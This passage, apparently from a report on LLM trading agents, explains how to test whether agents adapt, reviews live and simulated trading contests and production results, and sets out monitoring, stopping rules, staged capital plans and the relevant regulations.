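The first term comes from noise and the second from old data. The errors below, in squared percentage points, assume σ = 1% and a change 60 days ago.

| Window | Change of 0.1 points | Change of 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |
| 120 days | 0.0108 | 0.0308 |
| 250 days | 0.0098 | 0.0560 |
| 500 days | 0.0097 | 0.0717 |

After the smaller change, the 250-day window is more accurate than the 60-day one, even though 190 of its days come from the old market. After the larger change, its error is more than three times as large. The two windows are equally accurate when the change is about 0.15 points. More generally, old data helps whenever the change is smaller than σ ÷ √m, the standard error of the average over the new days, which is 0.13 points here.

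In practice, the developer knows neither the date nor the size of the change. Even the best result in the first column corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 percentage points a day, twice the average daily return of 0.05% in earlier examples. Volatility is much easier to estimate. If returns follow a bell curve, 60 days of data give the standard deviation with a standard error of about 9%. A short window therefore makes sense for volatility and a long one for average returns.

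Gradually reducing the weight of older days avoids a sharp cutoff. Pei and colleagues multiply the weight of each past day by e^(−age ÷ 252). With a long history, the last 60 days receive 21% of the total weight, close to the 24% they receive in a 250-day window, so this setting adapts about as slowly as that window.

Moving the training window also removes older examples. After a calm year, a 250-day window contains no turbulent days, so the network is retrained without examples that could prepare it for the next crash. Keeping some old turbulent days in the training data helps if the same conditions still lead to the same returns.

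### How updates follow noise or leak test data

Suppose two prompts are equally good, and every week the developer keeps whichever earned more. The choice is effectively random, so the agent switches prompts about 26 times a year. If the prompts invest half of the portfolio differently, each switch sells that half and buys other assets with the proceeds. If each sale and purchase costs 0.10% of its value, switching costs 2.6% of the portfolio a year with no expected benefit.

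A stricter rule would accept an update only when its lead is larger than chance would explain, but confirming such a lead can take years. Suppose the new version really earns 0.02% more per day, or about 5% a year, and the daily difference between the versions has a standard deviation of 0.3%. Detecting the improvement would take about 1,800 trading days, according to the power formula used earlier. The effects of updates that control volatility or reduce trading costs can be detectable much sooner.

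An adapting agent may learn from the test period, provided each decision uses only results that were available before it. If the agent scores a trade by its 20-day return, it cannot add the lesson to memory until those 20 days have passed. Test results can also leak through the settings of the update method. *EvolveTrade* compares update intervals over the same months as its main test, so picking the five-day interval from that comparison would use test results to choose a setting.

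A risk rule in the crypto system is a clearer case. It keeps at least 18% of the portfolio in Bitcoin when markets are volatile. Pei and colleagues state that they fixed all such values before the test. But they justify this one by noting that Bitcoin gained 40.9% in volatile periods while an equal mix of other coins lost 8.5%, and these figures match their results for the test period. They also report how often the system held less than 18% in Bitcoin before they added the rule. The economy agent also weights social media posts by likes and views collected after the test period, so a post's weight can reflect attention it received later.

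The LLM that writes the updates can be another source of leaks. If it memorized the April 2025 sell-off, it may write a rule that prepares the agent for it, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the agent had adapted. Tests of adaptation therefore need to use market data from after the training cutoffs of both the trading model and the updating model. Turning a strategy into code, as FactFin does, doesn't remove this risk if an LLM revises the code during the test.

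### Running a frozen twin

To test fairly whether adapting helps, the developer can start two copies of the agent on the same day, with the same model version, prompt, memory, data and trading costs, and let only one update itself. The developer then compares their daily returns using the paired block bootstrap described earlier, and also compares their drawdowns, exposure and turnover.

Each copy needs several runs, because adaptation adds randomness. In *EvolveTrade*, returns varied more between runs with rewriting than with the fixed prompt in five of the six months, and varied equally in the sixth. In April 2025, the standard deviation was 1.19 points with rewriting and 0.36 without. A third copy can receive placebo updates, which the same LLM writes from shuffled results. If the placebo does as well as the real updates, any gain comes from changing the prompt, not from learning.

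The developer writes down the update rule before the test. It should specify when updates happen, which data they use, what they may change and what improvement they need to show. The rule includes the prompt for the LLM that writes the updates. It can also set limits, such as a 20% cap on cash unless volatility passes a threshold, which would have prevented an unexplained rise in cash to 40%.

During the test, the system logs the date of each update, the data behind it, the full old and new versions, and the stated reason. The developer can later use this log to replay the test without a particular update and measure what it contributed.

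The test should also return to the earlier market regime. Here is a hypothetical result.

| Phase | Adapting agent | Frozen twin | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | +4% | +4% | 0 |
| Turbulent | −3% | −8% | +5 |
| Calm again | +1% | +4% | −3 |

A test that stopped after the second phase would show a gain of 5 points. The third phase shows that the agent kept its cautious rules after the turbulence had ended. If calm markets last much longer than turbulent ones, those rules could cost more than they saved. The developer can try restoring the saved calm-market version when the estimated probability of turbulence falls, then repeat the whole sequence against the same twin.

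The *EvolveTrade* tests are too short to show this problem clearly, since even the longest covers only 50 trading days. The crypto test is long enough and includes many regime changes, but its results combine all days with the same label. Separating the first 20 days after each return to a rising market from the later days would show how quickly the system recovers its earlier behavior.

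## Live testing, monitoring and stopping rules

A developer can also run an agent and a frozen copy of it on live prices, which no model can have memorized. If the agent trades with real money, the test includes fees, rejected orders and prices that move before an order fills. Many tests described as live, including *LIVEMACE*, use current prices but simulated money, so they leave out most of these.

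Luck still affects the results of live tests. Wang notes that a live arena covers each trading day only once, and that running several copies of the agent doesn't add market history. A test of a few weeks also tends to cover only one market regime.

### Agent Market Arena

*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Market Arena, which ran with simulated money from August 1 to September 30, 2025. It combined four agent designs with five language models, making 20 agents. Each day, every agent received the same prices and news summary, then chose to buy, sell or hold each of two stocks and two cryptocurrencies.

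| Asset | Buy-and-hold | Range of agents' returns | Agents that beat buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +46.9% | −38.7% to +40.8% | 0 of 20 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | −13.9% to +23.7% | 16 of 20 |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | −14.5% to +5.0% | 2 of 20 |
| Ether | +18.6% | −13.1% to +39.7% | 5 of 20 |

The paper concludes that LLM agents consistently outperform buy-and-hold, but they did so in only 23 of the 80 results. Sixteen of those 23 were for BioMarin, the only asset whose price fell, where an agent could beat buy-and-hold just by holding less of the stock.

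Ten of the 23 wins came from one design, HedgeFundAgent, whose returns were identical to the hundredth of a percent with all five models. The paper credits the way this design combines many sub-agents. A simpler explanation is that the model had no effect on its trades, in which case the ten wins are really two results counted five times each. The paper also concludes that an agent's design matters more than its model, but the TradeAgent design's returns on Tesla ranged from −38.7% to +21.9% depending on the model.

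The agents also seem to have traded for different lengths of time. TradeAgent with GPT-4o lost 4.25% on Tesla, which the paper annualizes to −54.22%. Those figures fit a test of 14 trading days, but the buy-and-hold figures fit one of 41.

### Real money in Alpha Arena

The startup Nof1 ran its Alpha Arena trading contests with real money. Its paper *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, which ended on November 3, 2025, after 17 days. Six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price and never expire, on six cryptocurrencies. Every two to three minutes, each model received prices and indicators but no news. The models could use leverage, taking positions larger than the money behind them.

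ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances posted by Nof1's founder, but Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives different figures for the four losing models.

| Model | Return from posted balances | Return in Sina's report |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +4.9% | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −42.0% | −30.8% |
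| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −45.6% | −56.7% |
| Grok 4 | −57.9% | −45.3% |
| GPT-5 | −58.7% | −62.7% |

Bitcoin began and ended the season at about $107,000, so holding it would have returned roughly zero. The models' results could be so extreme in such a market because they traded with leverage. On October 19, Claude bought about $67,000 of Bitcoin with an account worth $10,259. By the next day Bitcoin had risen 2.6%, and the position had gained 17% of the account's earlier value. A 2.6% fall would have lost as much, unless an automatic sale had limited the loss.

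A Sharpe ratio measured over 17 days of round-the-clock trading has a standard error of about 4.6, so the ranking is weak evidence of skill. Nof1 acknowledges the short period and the lack of statistical rigor. A developer can learn more from its trial runs, in which several models misread a price list that ran from newest to oldest, even though the prompt stated the order. Fees dominated early results until Nof1 changed the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades.

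The next season, 1.5, ran from November 19 to December 3, 2025. The models traded contracts that track US technology stocks. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) lists four contests: a standard one with news and memory, one that stressed protecting capital, one that showed each model its rivals' results, and one that required high leverage. Eight models entered each contest with $10,000 apiece, for a total of $320,000 across the four contests.

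According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and together the accounts lost about a third of their money. The S&P 500 rose about 3% over the same dates. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% with 158 trades in the contest that showed rivals' results. A Qwen model had won the first season with only 43 trades, but Qwen made 1,418 in that contest, so a developer who had picked Qwen because it traded rarely would have seen it trade often within a month.

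When many models compete, at least one will probably make money. According to a count by the blog Flat Circle, cited by ThinkAdvisor, each of 11 trading arenas had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

### CSTrader in a falling market

*CSTrader* (Shi, Luo et al., 2026) tested agents in a market that fell sharply. Each agent started with $10,000 in simulated money and traded skins, which are decorative weapon designs in the video game Counter-Strike 2, from September 25 to November 15, 2025. A game update in October caused a crash, and a broad index of skins lost 15.6% over the full period. All seven models beat the index, with returns from −6.5% to +7.6%.

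Lower exposure explains part of this. Grok 4.1 had a beta of 0.51, which alone would imply a loss of about 8.0%, close to its actual loss of 6.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a similar beta, 0.47, but gained 7.6%, so exposure doesn't explain its result. The gain could still be luck, because its Sharpe ratio of 0.49 has a standard error of about 2.6.

The paper calls this live trading, but the runs with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash must have replayed recorded data, because both models came out in December 2025. Replays let researchers compare designs after seeing what the market did. For example, a version that followed the mood of Reddit posts earned 0.4%, while one that did the opposite earned 5.9%. Betting against popular opinion suits a period with a crash, but it could lose money in a long rise.

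### Six months of agents in production

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* covers many more agents than these contests did. It reports on two systems that one research group ran for a total of 90 days between February and August 2026, with a gap of more than two months between the two.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | February 26 to March 18 | June 8 to August 15 |
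| Size | 3,505 accounts funded by users | 500 to 599 agents created by users |
| Money | Real | Mostly simulated |
| Market | 12 small, highly speculative cryptocurrencies | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Result | The median account lost about half its money; 16% made a profit | 41% of recent trades made money, compared with 50% for ordinary traders on the same exchange |

Users set sliders for risk, trade frequency and other preferences, and described a strategy in words. In the second system, each step up on the risk slider raised leverage by about 0.4 times the money behind the position. Written instructions that gave a leverage figure also worked, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between that figure and the agents' actual leverage.

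Market conditions had almost no effect on leverage. When 6,400 positions were sorted into six groups by the market's recent volatility, median leverage was 5.0 in every group, although volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the calmest. From the calmest group to the most volatile, the median return per position fell from −0.11% to −0.98%, and the share of positions forcibly closed under the exchange's rules rose from 0.7% to 4.3%. These agents would score about zero on the response score used earlier for stress tests.

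A slider setting overrode the strategy text only if the system enforced the setting. In the first system, agents on the lowest activity setting traded more often if their strategy text encouraged it, but still traded in only 4% of their turns. In the second system, the text often overrode the frequency slider. A developer who wants a firm limit therefore has to put it in the code that places orders.

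The researchers also tried to reduce risk by prompting agents to calculate how far a price could move before their position was forcibly closed. Agents that stated this distance took positions of the same size as before. A fixed rule that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain raised the average return by 0.39 percentage points per position, mostly by avoiding very large losses. Neither this rule nor any of the other 15 exit rules tested made the agents profitable.

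Protective orders can also fail. During one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions in the second system without them. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) report a similar fault in four agents run by their own company, where a configuration setting disabled automatic exits from August 13 to 25, 2026. Across the study's 2,627 mostly simulated trades, 97.5% of gross losses stayed within the limits the agents had declared. An agent can obey its limits and still lose money, however. The agent that traded most followed its rules but lost 0.04% per trade.

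The production study compared three models by replaying 416 recorded situations from seven days in June. It measured regret, here the gap between a model's result and the best one achievable. The models' average regret was between 2.63% and 2.64%, too close to separate them. Their choices differed much more in stability, as described earlier. Claude Fable 5 was the most stable, but it didn't pick better trades than the two Qwen models, and all three picked about as well as chance. Stability is still useful for monitoring, because a change in a stable model's behavior is easier to notice.

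### Monitoring inputs, decisions, risk and returns

Returns are the slowest sign that something is wrong, so a developer should check the agent's inputs first, then its decisions, its risk and finally its returns.

| What to check | Examples | How soon a fault can show |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Late news, frozen prices, values outside the training range, a new model version | Before the next trade |
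| Decisions | Number of trades, share of "hold" answers, answers to saved test situations | Within days |
| Risk | Exposure, largest position, volatility, positions without protective orders | The same day to about two weeks |
| Returns | Sharpe ratio, lead over a comparable strategy | Months to years |

Inputs include the agent's memory. One agent in the production study opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. Comparing the text the model receives with the current settings would catch the mismatch before the agent trades.

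Rerunning an agent on saved test situations helps detect a change in the model itself. Suppose the agent normally gives its usual answer in 80 of 100 saved situations. That count has a standard error of about 4, so a drop to 65 is very unlikely to be chance. A market change can't have caused the drop either, because the situations stay the same. The developer should then check whether the vendor has updated the model.

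### The CUSUM rule for returns

A developer who looks at the Sharpe ratio every day and stops the agent whenever it looks bad will have many false alarms. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, lets the developer choose how often they occur. It keeps a running sum of shortfalls, S, that can't go below zero:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + k − z).

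Here z is the day's return above the risk-free rate divided by its usual standard deviation, and k is halfway between the old average of z and the lower average the developer wants to detect. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a chosen level, h.

An annualized Sharpe ratio of 1 corresponds to an average z of 1/√252 = 0.063. The k for detecting a fall to zero is half of that, 0.0315. If S is 4.00, a portfolio loss of one standard deviation raises it to 5.03, while a gain of half a standard deviation lowers it to 3.53.

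A standard approximation, developed by David Siegmund, gives the average wait for an alarm. Let u = 0.063 × (h + 1.17), where 1.17 corrects for checking only once a day. The average wait is

- 504 × (e^u − u − 1) days if the Sharpe ratio is still 1;
- 504 × (e^(−u) + u − 1) days if it has fallen to zero.

The number 504 is 1 ÷ (2k²). With h = 17, u is 1.14. False alarms then come about every 500 trading days, and detecting the fall takes about 230. Fewer false alarms mean slower detection:

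| Alarm level h | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 250 | 140 |
| 17 | 500 | 230 |
| 25 | 1,260 | 420 |
| 32 | 2,520 | 610 |

These figures assume that returns are independent and that the agent's true Sharpe ratio was 1 at the start. If a lucky backtest overstated the ratio and its true value was always 0.5, the alarm at h = 17 would go off after about 330 days on average. The developer might then look for a market change that never happened.

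Applying the rule to the difference between the agent's returns and those of a similar strategy speeds up detection. If the agent and the strategy have equal volatility and a correlation of 0.9, and only the agent's average return falls, the wait drops from 230 days to about 120 at the same rate of false alarms.

A doubling of volatility shows up much sooner, even with a simpler rule that raises an alarm after any daily move larger than 3.09 standard deviations. If returns are normally distributed, a move that large has a 1 in 500 chance each day before the change. After volatility doubles, the same limit is only 1.545 of the new standard deviations and has a 12% chance of being exceeded each day, so the alarm takes about eight trading days on average. Real returns have fatter tails, so the developer would need a higher limit to keep false alarms equally rare, and detection would take somewhat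 longer.

### A plan for adding, cutting and restoring capital

Suppose a developer expects an agent to have an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1 and a daily volatility of 1%, which means an average return of 0.063% a day above the risk-free rate. The developer could add money in stages.

| Stage | Share of planned capital | Minimum trading days | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated orders at live prices | 0% | 20 | No missing inputs; the emergency stop works |
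| Small real account | 5% | 60 | Real trading costs match the backtest; every position has its protective order |
| Larger real account | 25% | 120 | No breach of limits; the agent has passed a drill with doubled volatility |
| Full capital | 100% | | |

None of the conditions requires a profit, because an agent with no skill has a 31% chance of a Sharpe ratio above 1 over 60 days. If the agent is as good as expected, waiting 200 days costs about 10.5% of the planned capital in missed returns. If it isn't, at most a quarter of the capital is at risk during that time.

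Once the agent is running, three rules protect the money. Code separate from the LLM should enforce them, so that they still work if the model fails or misreads its instructions.

**After a volatility alarm, the developer halves the exposure.** The developer calculates volatility per dollar invested, so that the cut itself doesn't make the market look calm. Exposure returns to normal after 20 trading days if volatility has come down. A false alarm costs 0.63% in missed returns and, if trades cost 0.10% of their value, another 0.10% in trading costs. With one false alarm every 500 days, the total is about 0.4% a year, which is cheap for a rule that reacts within two weeks.

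After a CUSUM alarm, the agent moves to cash and is reviewed for 60 trading days, during which it continues trading with simulated money. A false alarm costs about 4.0%, including the cost of selling and buying back the portfolio. Allowing for the time spent in review, that comes to 1.8% a year, or about a ninth of the expected return. Halving the exposure instead of selling everything would halve this cost.

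The agent stops trading when its drawdown reaches 20%. This limit works almost like a CUSUM rule with k set to zero. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would reach it through bad luck about once every 1,350 trading days, or five years, and an agent with a ratio of zero would reach it after about 450 days. The limit is therefore a slow test of skill and serves mainly to cap losses.

The developer also needs a limit on losses within a day, because all three rules use daily prices. The emergency stop should have separate commands for blocking new orders, canceling pending orders and selling the agent's holdings. Blocking new orders may be enough after a data fault, and selling everything in a crash could mean accepting poor prices.

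Good simulated results during the review don't justify a restart, for the same reason that profits don't decide the earlier stages. If the developer finds and fixes a fault, the agent restarts at 25% of capital under a new version number, with S back at zero. If the developer finds nothing, the alarm may have been false, and the same version can also restart at 25%. A second alarm within 250 trading days retires that version. Two false alarms can occur that close together, so the plan will sometimes retire a good agent.

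### What the rules require

In the European Union, investment firms that trade by algorithm must follow Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 (RTS 6), which has applied since January 2018. Before using an algorithm or changing it substantially, a firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading. The testing must ensure that the algorithm keeps working in stressed markets and that the firm can switch it off when necessary. The firm must also set limits in advance on instruments, orders and positions, which resembles the staged plan above.

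RTS 6 also requires a kill function that can immediately cancel all of the firm's unexecuted orders. Real-time alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event. Firms must review and validate their systems every year, including stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. These tests check whether the software can handle a busy market, but an agent can pass them and still hold too much stock in a crash.

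The Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires US brokers that give customers access to exchanges to have automatic controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like errors. The broker itself has to control these checks and review them regularly. The checks limit the damage an agent's orders can do, but they don't test whether its strategy still works.

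US guidance for banks comes closer to answering that question. The 2011 model-risk guidance, SR 11-7, called for independent validation, ongoing monitoring and comparison of a model's forecasts with actual outcomes. In April 2026, banking regulators replaced it with a revised version that excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank can still apply the 2011 principles to an LLM agent.

Brokers can set stricter rules. Hong (2026), in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*, reports that Scalable Capital requires customers to approve every trade an AI assistant prepares and doesn't let assistants withdraw money. Approval gives a person a chance to catch an oversized order, but it also delays urgent sales, so a developer who relies on automatic exits should check whether those exits need approval too.

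### What traders said in late 2026

*Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that in November 2026 professional traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to protect their jobs for a while. A month earlier, Alex Svanevik, who runs the crypto analytics company Nansen, had predicted that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028 (Ang, 2026, *Who's trading your crypto?*). Both the traders and Svanevik have a stake in the outcome, and their markets differ, since crypto trading relies much less on personal relationships.

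Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, also has an interest in agents succeeding, because his company is building a system for creating them. He nevertheless said, according to ThinkAdvisor, that LLMs can't yet make money on their own, partly because they mistime trades and choose the wrong position sizes.

Hong describes a June 2026 experiment by the investment firm Elm Wealth that found the same weakness in position sizing. Four AI models received old newspaper front pages and bet on how markets had moved. Claude beat human players in 76% of sessions, but the models' average stock positions were 7 to 12 times their capital. At 12 times, a move of 8.4% in the wrong direction wipes out the account, and the US stock market has moved more than 9% in a day seven times since 2000.
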